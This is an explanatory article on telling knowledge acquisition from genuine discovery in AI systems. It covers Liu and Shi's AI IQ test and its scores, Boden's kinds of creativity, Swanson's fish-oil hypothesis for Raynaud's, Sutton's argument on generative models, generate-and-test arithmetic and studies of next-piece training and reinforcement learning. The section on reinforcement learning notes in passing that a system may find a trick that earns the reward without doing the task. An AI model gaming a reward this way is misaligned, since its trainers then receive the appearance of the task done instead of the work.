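# Knowledge acquisition and knowledge innovation in AI systems

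## What counts as learning and what counts as discovery

Researchers who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems distinguish between knowledge acquisition and knowledge innovation. Acquisition means taking in information from outside, for example by recognising printed text, speech or an image. Innovation means producing true or useful knowledge that was in neither the system nor its sources. Mastery, which lies between the two, means storing knowledge and using it correctly, as in answering a factual question, translating a sentence or doing a calculation. A system can excel at acquisition and mastery without adding to what people know.

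The three terms follow *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015). In its 2014 test, search engines scored close to zero on innovation.

### One fact, three abilities

One fact in a physiology textbook is that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous, so it flows more easily. Software has acquired this fact if it converts a scan of the page into the correct text, but not if it misreads "viscous" as "vicious".

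Suppose an AI system reads a textbook sentence about what fish oil does to blood. The system has learned the fact if, a month later, it can answer a question about it or translate the sentence into Portuguese. The translation may be new, but its content was already in the textbook. Innovation begins when the system uses the fact to reach a conclusion that no book or article records, such as that fish oil might relieve a particular disease, and the conclusion turns out to be true.

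Liu and Shi express the same idea with sets. K stands for all knowledge about the real world, Kₛ for the part that intelligent systems currently share, and Kₘ for what a particular machine M owns. An input function adds elements to Kₘ from outside. A control function copies, deletes, transforms and collates the contents of Kₘ, and its results stay inside Kₘ. An innovation function N takes Kₘ and returns elements of K that lie in neither Kₘ nor Kₛ:

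N(Kₘ) ⊆ K − (Kₘ ∪ Kₛ)

Since K contains only what is true of the real world, a falsehood does not count, however new it is.

The scheme does not settle whether a mathematical proof counts as innovation. A proof transforms axioms that the machine already has, so it could instead fall under the control function, where it adds nothing. Rediscovery is also hard to classify. Liu and Shi describe a machine's own innovations as knowledge that it created itself and did not import from the shared stock. A machine that worked out Pythagoras's theorem unaided would fit that description, but the theorem could not be an output of N because it is already in Kₛ. Settling such cases requires a definition of "new".

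### New to whom, and worth what

Psychologists who study creativity have long used a two-part definition. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who traced its history in 2012, wrote that "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham, 2023, *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Other writers call the two parts novelty and value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for requiring value, which is that a meaningless string of letters can be new but worthless. This is especially relevant to software that can generate unlimited amounts of new text.

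Some scholars reject the value condition. According to Abraham, the psychologist Robert Weisberg would drop it because judgements of value change over time, and any list of creative works based on them would change too. The philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that does not even work as a torture device, and hold that it may still be creative. Their example bears more on the use of the word "creative" than on knowledge, where value mostly means truth or usefulness. A failed proof can be ingenious, but it does not establish the theorem. Weisberg's objection is harder to dismiss, because experts can disagree for a long time about whether a correct result is important.

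In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is historically creative if, so far as we know, nobody had it before. Calculus was new to Newton even though, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz developed it first. Newton deserves credit, according to the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, because he did not copy.

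Boden gives an example of how easily this credit can be lost. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is imaginative, although Shakespeare made it first. But we might think less of it if an adult had been talking around the subject with her and had slipped in one or two of the key ideas.

People who study how minds work are mainly interested in whether an idea is new to whoever produced it, while people who want a cure or a theorem need one that is new to the world. A child, who has read little, often comes up with ideas that are new to the child but already known to others. The two kinds of newness overlap more in an AI system trained on a large share of everything people have written, because its training data may already include most of what the world has recorded. It is also much harder to establish what that training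 data included than what a child has already learned.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they come about. One way is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar pattern, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. A computer could easily pair ideas endlessly, but it is difficult to find a pair that has an intelligible link and that people think worth having. That usually takes a rich store of knowledge.

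The other two ways involve what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking with its own elements and rules, such as chess, the limerick or a branch of chemistry. Exploring a space means producing something that its rules already allowed. Dickens did this when he put seven adjectives before "sinner" to describe Scrooge, since English grammar sets no limit on their number. Transforming a space means changing its rules so that people can think things they couldn't before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lobachevsky and other mathematicians, who developed non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, which concerns parallel lines.

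Boden had examples of each kind of program well before today's language models. JAPE made punning jokes by combination. AARON explored a style of line drawing well enough for galleries to exhibit the results. A few programs altered their own rules. One of them, AM (the "automatic mathematician"), reached some interesting ideas that were not specifically in its code but that people already had. In Boden's view, getting a program to transform its rules is easier than stating our values clearly enough for it to tell which results are good.

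### Undiscovered public knowledge

The line between looking something up and discovering it is least clear when all the pieces are already in print. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson called this undiscovered public knowledge. He meant two bodies of research that share no articles or authors and have few citations between them, but that each hold half of an argument. *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface*, a paper about software that grew out of his work, quotes him comparing this to a puzzle whose pieces different people made separately and which, once assembled, shows a picture that nobody had planned or seen.

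His best-known example, from 1986, concerns Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, sets out the steps:

- Articles on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells.
- That suggested a search of the literature on blood, restricted to titles that did not mention Raynaud's.
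- Articles there showed that dietary fish oil lowers the viscosity of blood and makes red cells more flexible.

Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's. Each half of the argument was public, and nobody had joined them.

Three years later, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reported a double-blind trial of the idea. Thirty-two patients took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil and then had their hands chilled in water. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those with the secondary form, which accompanies another illness, did not.

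The later evidence for Swanson's hypothesis is too weak to support the common claim that experiment confirmed it. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled the available trials, including three of essential fatty acids, and found no significant effect for any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were of poor quality. The hypothesis was certainly new, but it is still not settled whether it is true, and for which patients.

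Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who work on such tools, explain in an essay for the OECD why a machine could not have done the same just by joining every pair of facts that share a middle term. If one article links A to B and another links B to C, then a link from A to C is a natural hypothesis, but the literature contains an astronomical number of such chains, so the hard part is filtering them. Smalheiser and colleagues also note that the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the more surprising it is but, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true.

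*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) describes a method that processed almost 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main index of medical articles, and ranked everything that shared intermediate terms with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the method simply counted shared terms, and 1,512th under a more refined measure. The low rank partly reflects how little anyone had written about the link. Even so, a researcher working down either list would have had to consider more than a thousand other candidates before reaching fish oil.

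A search engine could have returned every article Swanson needed, but none of those articles contained his hypothesis. The harder it was to pick the right articles, the more such a case counts as discovery.

### How AI systems learn and search

A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict each piece of text in a very large collection from the pieces before it. If the model gives the actual next piece a probability p, its error is −log p, and training adjusts billions of numbers in the model to lower the average error. A model trained on many physiology textbooks will give "viscosity" a high probability after "fish oil lowers blood". This single procedure produces both acquisition and a good deal of mastery. Whether it can also produce innovation is disputed.

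Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system tries a task and receives a reward based on the result, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic test, such as whether a program runs correctly. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the system can find a method that its trainers never wrote down, or a trick that earns the reward without doing the task.

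A finished model can also search, by proposing many candidate answers and using a checker, a procedure that tests whether an answer is right, to reject the wrong ones. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but confirming that 83 and 97 do takes a few seconds. In mathematics the checker may be Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. In chemistry or medicine it is more often an experiment, which takes far more time and money per candidate. A good checker removes much of the filtering problem that Smalheiser and colleagues describe, but it only tests correctness, so Lean will accept a valid proof even if the theorem is dull or a century old.

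Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can repeat an answer and appear to have worked it out. Deleting exact copies does not fully solve the problem, because the same answer may remain in another language, in different notation or in an obscure thesis. One defence is a time-split test, which uses only findings published after the training data's cutoff date. Claimed discoveries carry the same risk, because somebody may have published the result decades ago and specialists may have forgotten it.

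### Four questions to ask of a claimed discovery

When someone claims that a machine has found something new, it helps to ask whether the finding is correct, whether it appears in earlier work, whether it matters, and who contributed which part.

Correctness is easiest to settle in mathematics, where a proof checker can do most of the verification, provided that the formal statement matches the question people asked. In other fields, it may take years. The fish-oil hypothesis had a favourable trial within three years, but a review two decades after that was discouraging.

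No one can be certain that an idea has never appeared before, which is why Boden's definition of historical creativity includes the words "so far as we know". A wide search by specialists raises confidence that the idea is new, but a single match in an old journal shows that it is not.

No checker can verify that a result is important, but one can ask experts or wait to see who builds on it. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* found five papers on Raynaud's and fish oil, and three of them, including Swanson's own, were about text mining. By that measure, Swanson's finding mattered more to information science than to medicine.

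The division of labour between people and programs is often the hardest part to reconstruct. Boden describes programs that evolve coloured images by making random changes to their own rules, while a person picks the most pleasing images in each generation to breed the next. The images are new, and neither the person nor the program could have made them alone. With an AI system, one has to find out who chose the problem, who supplied hints, who built the checker, and who noticed that one output among thousands was worth keeping.

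## The 2014 test that put machine innovation near zero

In 2014 Feng Liu and Yong Shi, two Chinese computer scientists, set out to rank machines and people on a single scale of intelligence. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others had warned that AI might threaten humanity. Liu and Shi thought that judging this warning required measuring how far machines had come and how fast they were improving. They tested 50 search engines, along with people aged 6, 12 and 18. Google scored highest among the engines, at 26.5 points out of 100. The six-year-old scored 55.5 and the eighteen-year-old 97.

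### A model for machines and people

The Turing test, in which a judge questions a computer and a person and tries to tell them apart, gives a single verdict and depends heavily on the judge. Liu and Shi wanted a test that scored each ability separately, as the Wechsler scale does for human intelligence. They began with the von Neumann architecture, the standard computer design, which has a calculator, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. They added a store of knowledge shared by many systems, and a component that derives new knowledge from old and writes it into memory.

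Under this "standard intelligent model", any intelligent system acquires knowledge, masters it, innovates and gives feedback (expresses its knowledge to the outside world). The formal version has a separate set for knowledge that the system created itself. If that set is always empty, the system belongs to a lower type than people, however much knowledge it takes in from outside. Liu and Shi placed the whole internet in this lower type, along with simpler living things.

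### Fifteen subtests

The scale has 15 subtests. Twenty psychology experts set the weights using the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling a panel's judgements, and gave innovation almost two-thirds of the marks.

| Ability | Subtest | Weight | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition (10%) | Text | 3% | Accept "1+1=?" as typed text |
| | Sound | 3% | Accept the same question read aloud |
| | Image | 4% | Accept it drawn on paper |
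| Mastery (15%) | General knowledge | 6% | Name the longest river in the world |
| | Translation | 3% | Put one Chinese word into French |
| | Calculation | 6% | Multiply 25 by 4 |
| Innovation (65%) | Ordering | 5% | Sort eight numbers by size |
| | Association | 12% | Birds go with the sky; what goes with fish? |
| | Creation | 12% | Tell a story using sky, rainbow, panda, mountain and hunter |
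| | Speculation | 12% | Guess the weather when most people hold umbrellas |
| | Selection | 12% | Find the odd one out: snake, tree, tiger, dog, rabbit |
| | Discovery of laws | 12% | Continue 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 |
| Feedback (10%) | Text | 3% | Answer "1 plus 1" in writing |
| | Sound | 3% | Answer it aloud |
| | Image | 4% | Answer it with a picture |

The total, which Liu and Shi call the absolute IQ, is a weighted sum:

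IQ_A = F₁W₁ + F₂W₂ + … + F₁₅W₁₅

Here Fᵢ is the mark on subtest i, from 0 to 100, and Wᵢ is that subtest's weight. Liu and Shi (2015) printed a bank of 42 questions in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*. Each of the six input and output subtests had one question worth 100 marks, and each of the other nine had four questions worth 25 marks apiece.

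The tester used a Windows XP computer with the Chinese version of Internet Explorer 9. An engine got no marks for a question if the tester could not enter it, if the answer took more than three minutes, or if the first search result did not contain the right answer.

A second formula compares each participant with the group by subtracting the group's average from the participant's total, dividing by the standard deviation and adding 100. Ordinary IQ scales also multiply the deviation by 15, but this formula does not. The eighteen-year-old's relative score of 104.85 is therefore nearly five standard deviations above the average of a group made up almost entirely of search engines, though it would be unremarkable on an ordinary IQ scale. Google's printed relative score, 102.13, must be a mistake, since the formula gives about 100.7.

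### What the engines and the people scored

Adding up the weighted marks for each ability gives these points:

| Ability | Maximum | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mastery | 15 | 13.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 12 |
| Innovation | 65 | 0 | 32.5 | 57.75 | 65 |
| Feedback | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

Liu and Shi concluded that search engines had matched or overtaken people in general knowledge, translation and calculation, but that their ability to innovate was "almost zero". In the printed results, all 50 engines scored exactly zero on every innovation subtest.

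The claim about mastery holds for Google, which missed one general knowledge question and got all the translations and calculations right. The eighteen-year-old also missed one general knowledge question and could do only half of the translations. But 20 of the 50 engines scored zero for mastery. Nineteen of those ended with 6 points, which they earned by accepting and returning typed text.

The human sample is much less clear. Liu and Shi mention three human subjects in one 2015 paper and 150 in the other, in three groups of 50, but the heading above the human results in the second paper refers to twenty children. Every human mark on every subtest is a multiple of 25. One person answering four questions would always produce such marks, but an average over 50 people almost never would. The six-year-old's 55.5 may therefore be one child's score or a rough typical score. Small differences between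 people and machines are unreliable, but the difference on the innovation items is large.

An earlier run with seven engines showed how much the total score could depend on a product's features. In *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm*, Liu reported 25 points for the Chinese engine so.com and 21 for Google, and said Google trailed its Chinese rivals mainly because it had no tool for entering pictures. Picture input is worth 4 points, which equals the gap between so.com and Google.

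### How the weights produce the gap

A machine with full marks for everything except innovation would score 35 (10 + 15 + 10), well below the six-year-old. If all 15 subtests counted equally, it would score 60, because nine of them do not concern innovation. On a test with no innovation items, it would score 100. Perfect translation adds only 3 points, the same as one acceptable story.

Applied to the printed marks, the three ways of scoring give:

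| Scoring | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2014 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |
| Equal weights | 45 | 63.3 | 83.3 | 95 |
| No innovation items, rescaled to 100 | 75.7 | 65.7 | 76.4 | 91.4 |

With the innovation items removed, Google scores higher than the six-year-old and almost as high as the twelve-year-old. Someone who saw only the last row would think that search engines in 2014 were about as capable as a child leaving primary school, which is a reason to ask what any modern test of recall leaves out. The zeros appear in the separate marks whatever the weights are, but the weights affect whether they are visible in the total.

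There is no correct set of weights. *Modeling of Characteristics on Artificial Intelligence IQ Test* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2019), which Yong Shi co-wrote, called the experts' weights "very subjective" and proposed a replacement. The researchers searched published work for phrases linking each ability to intelligence, graded the phrases from very low to very high ("must entail" counted as very high, "an aspect of" as low), and turned the grades into numbers. Their method cuts the combined weight of the five 12% subtests from 60% to about 38%. With these weights, Google's 2014 answers would earn about 40 points and the six-year-old's about 67. Liu and colleagues regard the method as objective, although somebody still has to decide which phrases to pick and how strong each one is.

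### Whether the innovation items test innovation

Liu and Shi's formal definition requires innovation to produce true knowledge about the world that neither the machine nor the shared stock already contains. Almost none of their test questions could elicit such knowledge. The tester must know the answer to mark it, so a correct answer about umbrellas and rain is already in the shared stock. A story about a panda and a hunter may well be new, but it is fiction, which the definition excludes. Testing for innovation in this sense would require questions that nobody can yet answer and a way to check the replies.

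Ordering is the oddest task to count as innovation, because sorting eight numbers only rearranges what a machine already has, which is the control function's job in the formal model. Computers had been sorting numbers for decades by 2014, yet every search engine scored zero, presumably because a search engine looks for web pages that match a request instead of carrying it out. Liu and Shi had listed ordering under mastery in the earlier of their two 2015 papers and moved it to innovation in the later one.

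*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) revised the scale and reclassified both ordering and finding the odd one out as mastery. It added several abilities to innovation, including posing one's own questions and defining a goal, which are closer to what a researcher does. The paper gives no weights for the new scale. If the two reclassified subtests kept their old weights of 5% and 12%, a machine with no innovation could score 52 instead of 35 with the same answers to the same questions.

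At least one item has no single right answer. An employee goes home on 1 January, to a bar on 2 January, home on 3 January, and so on through 8 January. Where will he be on 13 February? If he keeps alternating, he will be at the bar, because 13 February is the 44th day of the year and he goes to the bar on even-numbered days. If he goes home on odd dates, he will be at home. The two rules first give different answers on 1 February, because January has 31 days.

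The marking rules also scored product design along with knowledge. Google lost 73.5 points, of which 65 were for innovation and 1.5 for the one general knowledge question it missed. It lost the other 7 because, like every other engine, it did not answer "How much is 1 plus 1" aloud or with a picture. An engine that listed the right page second got no points, though a person using it would have found the answer in a few seconds.

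The test items do probe abilities that a discoverer needs, such as noticing a pattern or seeing a link between two things. Boden would recognise the association questions as a very simple case of combining ideas. Human scores on the innovation questions rise with age from half marks to full marks, so the questions measure something that develops in children. Search engines of that period did contribute little that was new, because they were built to find pages that people had already written. But the test is weak evidence of this, because an engine that could innovate but had no means of replying to the questions would also have scored zero.

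Liu and Shi concluded from their search engine results that AI systems in general had very little ability to innovate. They had chosen search engines as typical of machine intelligence because these were among the most important applications on the internet. But search engines poorly represent programs built to create something, such as JAPE, which was generating jokes long before 2014.

### How a current language model would do

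A current language model would pass nearly all of the innovation items. It can write the stories, complete the analogies, pick out the tree from the animals and continue the number series with 22. Its result on the item about the employee and the bar would depend on which answer the marker preferred. A model that handled only text would lose the 14 points for sound and images but could reach 86, just above the twelve-year-old's score. One that could also listen, speak, see and draw could come close to 100.

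Most of the improvement from zero to nearly full marks is in mastery rather than innovation. The model can apply common knowledge to a question however it is phrased, which a search engine of 2014 could not. That is a large advance, and the stories could fairly be called psychologically creative if their plots were new to the model. But the improvement is not evidence that the model can discover something nobody knows. Contamination is also likely, because many of the questions have been public since 2014, though the items are so easy that a tester could simply write new ones.

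José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI, argues that human tests cannot directly measure the abilities of machines, although parts of them can be adapted. The scale's question about inferring rain from umbrellas illustrates one possible reason. A child who answers it correctly can usually make many other everyday inferences, so the question is informative about the child. We need separate evidence to know whether the same is true of a machine.

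### The scores of 2016

Liu and Shi had recommended repeating the test every year and watching for breakthroughs in innovation. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) gave results from a second round that began in February 2016. Google had risen to 47.28, Baidu from 23.5 to 32.92, and Microsoft's Bing from 13.5 to 31.98. Duer, a Chinese system that was not in the 2014 ranking, scored 37.2, and Apple's Siri scored 23.94. The paper reused the human scores from 2014, and by that comparison Google was 8 points behind the six-year-old, down from 29.

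The marking must have changed between the two rounds, because Google's score of 47.28 was impossible under the 2014 scheme. In 2014 each correct answer was worth 0.75 points for a translation, 1.25 for an ordering, 1.5 for a fact or a calculation, 3 for any other innovation item, and 3 or 4 for an input or output channel. These are all multiples of 0.25, so every total had to be one too, and 47.28 is not. Under the 2014 weights, a machine could score at most 35 without innovation points and would need at least 12.28 of them to reach 47.28. But since the marking changed, the score alone doesn't show that Google had begun to innovate.

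Liu and colleagues do not explain the change. The only clue is in the 2019 paper on the weights, where Fangyao Liu and colleagues say each question receives a score between 0 and 100. If testers gave partial credit this way, they could have reached 47.28 without changing the weights. But that paper credits Google's 47.28 to a 2015 publication, before the second round, so it is not a reliable guide to how testers marked the 2016 answers.

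Even with unchanged weights, the conclusion depends on what counts as innovation. Under the 2017 classification, a machine could score 52 without any innovation, so Google's entire score could have come from other abilities. The rise from 26.5 to 47.28 probably reflects a real improvement in the products, but the published figures don't show whether any of it was in innovation.

### Seven grades, and where AlphaGo fits

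The same 2017 paper sorts systems into seven grades:

- Grade 0 covers systems that can take in information but not give any out, or the reverse. It exists only in theory.
- Grade 1 is for things that exchange no information with a human tester, such as stones.
- Grade 2 systems respond to people but have fixed knowledge, as a washing machine does.
- Grade 3 adds knowledge that can grow, for example through a software upgrade.
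- Grade 4 adds the sharing of knowledge over a network. Liu and colleagues put Google Brain and Baidu Brain here.
- Grade 5 adds creation, and people are the main example.
- Grade 6 is for a system whose abilities approach infinity, which Liu and colleagues compare to God.

The mathematical conditions for grades 2, 3 and 4 require a creation score of exactly zero, so a system with even a slight ability to create fits none of them. This makes the grades useless for tracking gradual progress in innovation. If such a system shares its knowledge over a network, the formula puts it in grade 5 with human beings, although the written description of that grade has further requirements, including the ability to recognise whether a creation has value for people. Citing the grades as evidence that machines do not create would also be circular, because Liu and colleagues had to decide that a system did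 not create before they could place it in grade 2, 3 or 4.

They put AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, in grade 3. AlphaGo had produced games that nobody had played before, but in their view this did not make it creative. They compared it to a program that multiplies two large random numbers and does this 361 times, once for each point on a Go board. The resulting list would almost certainly be new, but the process would be entirely mechanical.

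The comparison shows that newness is not enough, and the usual definition of creativity also requires value. AlphaGo's moves had value, at least by the standards of Go, because they beat one of the best players alive. The remaining objection is that AlphaGo learned from human data and worked within rules that people had set. That objection is about how a system gets its results, but in the 2014 test the tester marked only the answers, regardless of how the six-year-old had learned that fish go with water.

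Liu and colleagues wrote that the case for innovation would be stronger if AlphaGo could obtain its own data, write its own programs and learn from simulated games, all without human help.

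## Theoretical arguments on whether a trained model can find anything new

Liu and colleagues concluded from the way AlphaGo worked that it was not creative. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, counts AlphaGo among the systems that do make discoveries. But in "AI Creativity and Discovery", a June 2026 talk, he argued that an ordinary generative model cannot make novel discoveries if it learned only by supervised learning, meaning from examples of what it should produce. If he is right, training such a model on more text would not enable it to make them.

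### Sutton's argument and Goldberg's reply

The argument, as reported in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, has five steps:

1. Supervised training teaches a model to produce outputs that resemble its examples.
2. When an output is good, the credit usually belongs to the examples.
3. When an output is really new, it goes beyond the examples. In answers to factual questions, people call this hallucination.
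4. Discovery requires producing variants, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all follow this pattern.
5. An ordinary generative model produces variants but does not evaluate them when it runs, so it cannot tell which of its new ideas are good.

Sutton illustrates this with an old joke about research that is both novel and good, except that "the parts that are good are not novel", and the novel parts are not good. He accepts that a model may produce something valuable by chance, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". In his view, then, a model can write down a new truth but cannot turn it into a discovery by itself. A person can do that by reading the outputs and keeping the right one, much as people do with Boden's programs that evolve images.

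Steps 2 and 3 are the weakest, because they leave out what a model can do with a rule it has learned from examples. A model that has learned long multiplication can multiply two 30-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Because the rule is correct, the product is correct as well as new. The product is trivial knowledge, but applying the rules for valid steps in a proof can lead to nontrivial results. Step 5 is harder to answer for a model working alone, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik also regards such models as imitators.

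Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, replied that Sutton's argument works only by defining language models too narrowly. If the term covers only networks that learned from examples and never evaluate their output, the conclusion is true almost by definition. But developers now usually add reinforcement learning after pretraining, and many run the finished model with tools and tests. Sutton accepts that this makes a difference. According to The Decoder, his examples of systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery" include Claude Code, a programming tool built on a language model. The disagreement seems to be more about what counts as a language model than about what machines can do.

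Sutton also objects that networks do most of their learning once and can then become rigid, and Goldberg's point does not answer this objection. A model that finds something useful will not have it the next day unless somebody saved it in a file or trained the model on it. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from their own experience, and he regards reliable continual learning as an unsolved problem.

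*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a different argument, that generative AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is quickly getting better at deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain what people observe. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, draws on a letter in which Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. His test case is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very little data to guide him. A proof checker would not have helped much with that jump, since it takes the axioms as given. But general relativity is a very demanding test, since almost no human scientist has done anything comparable, and the fish-oil hypothesis needed no new axioms.

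### Generate and test, in numbers

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right once in 10,000 attempts. Anyone who asks it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. But if it makes 100,000 independent attempts and a perfect checker examines each one, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

On average, ten answers will be right, and the checker will discard the rest. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that automatically scores the programs a language model writes, relies on this kind of filtering.

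The result is much worse if the checker makes mistakes. If it also passes one wrong answer in 1,000, about ten right answers arrive among about 100 wrong ones, so only one accepted answer in eleven is right. More generally, let p be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong answers that the checker passes. If it passes every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

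p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This is about one half when f equals p. f has to be well below p for most accepted answers to be right, so rarer discoveries need stricter checkers. Running the same checker again doesn't help if it repeats its mistakes. A second checker with the same error rate but independent errors would cut the 100 wrong answers to about 0.1 on average.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because checking can be both strict and fast. At one second per check, a single computer gets through 100,000 attempts in about 28 hours, and a hundred computers need 17 minutes. If each check were a week-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would take about 1,900 years. Experiments are also noisy. A clinical test that passes a useless treatment one time in 20 would let through about 5,000 wrong answers alongside the ten right ones. Researchers in medicine therefore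 have to narrow the list before they test anything, the filtering problem Smalheiser and colleagues describe. The same limit affects training. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning with automatic checks is confined to tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

A good checker cannot make up for a model that almost never proposes the right answer. If the model is right once in a billion attempts, 100,000 attempts have only about a 0.01% chance of producing a right answer. In the extreme case of typing at random with 30 symbols, hitting one particular 100-character proof would take about 10^148 attempts on average. Whether a model can find something new therefore depends heavily on how training changes p, the chance that a single attempt is right.

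### What next-piece prediction makes hard to learn

Predicting one piece of text at a time may be a poor way to learn some kinds of originality. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with four small tasks. The researchers could count original outputs exactly because they had generated all the training examples.

Two of the tasks are based on Boden's first kind of creativity, combining familiar things, and two on her second, exploring a space of rules. The researchers did not attempt her third kind, transformation.

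- In sibling discovery, a hidden family tree has five parents with 500 children each. The model sees examples that name two siblings and then their parent, and has to produce new ones.
- In triangle discovery, the model has to name three points that are all linked to one another in a hidden network of 999 points.
- In circle construction, it has to write a scrambled list of links that join nine points in a ring.
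- Line construction is the same, except that the links form a chain with two ends.

The score is the share of outputs that fit the pattern, do not appear in the training examples and do not repeat one another. In one example, a model produces eight sibling triplets. Three do not fit the tree, two are copied from the training examples and one is a repeat, which leaves two valid triplets and a score of 2/8.

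Nagarajan and colleagues compare sibling discovery to the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last. Next-piece prediction does little to teach a model to plan this way, because both siblings are already in the input when the model predicts the parent during training, so it only has to look up the parent they share. As a result, the model has to learn pair by pair which second sibling can follow each first one. With m parents and n children each, this takes on the order of m × n² examples (about 1.25 million in this task), compared with m × n (2,500) for a model that picks the parent first.

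The researchers compared ordinary next-piece training with two methods that make a model predict many pieces at once. In teacherless training, the model predicts the whole answer without seeing the correct earlier pieces. They used a mix of teacherless and ordinary training on Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its score rose on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. The other method, diffusion, starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over many steps. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-piece model of similar size, while teacherless training helped small models much less or not at all. The next-piece models failed mainly by repeating their training examples.

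When the researchers put the parent before the siblings, next-piece training did better, as the theory predicts, although it still fell short of teacherless training on the original order. They also placed a string of random letters before each training example and gave the model new random letters in the test. With these random letters, the outputs were varied and often original, even when the model always chose its most probable next piece. The researchers say they do not understand why this works.

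These experiments show that next-piece training is inefficient at learning such tasks, but Nagarajan and colleagues do not claim that it makes originality impossible. They expect the gap to shrink with more data. The new outputs follow the same pattern as the training examples, so their novelty is modest. In news summarisation, multi-piece training made larger models' summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every dataset. The researchers take no position on reinforcement learning, which rewards a complete answer instead of each next piece.

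### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In the best-known study of this question, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they drew n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random choice of k answers would include at least one of them:

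pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. At k = 1 the measure shows how reliable a model is, and at k = 256 it shows how many problems the model can solve at least once in 256 tries.

Training can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt while lowering its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves each in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The trained model scores higher on average with one attempt per problem (45% to 5%), but the original model scores higher with 100 attempts (about 99% to 50%).

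Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

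On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest, the original model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, but narrows its range. Other researchers call this sharpening. Some of the differences are small, and on an easier test the trained model led by 97.2% to 96.2% at 256 attempts after 150 training steps, but later fell behind.

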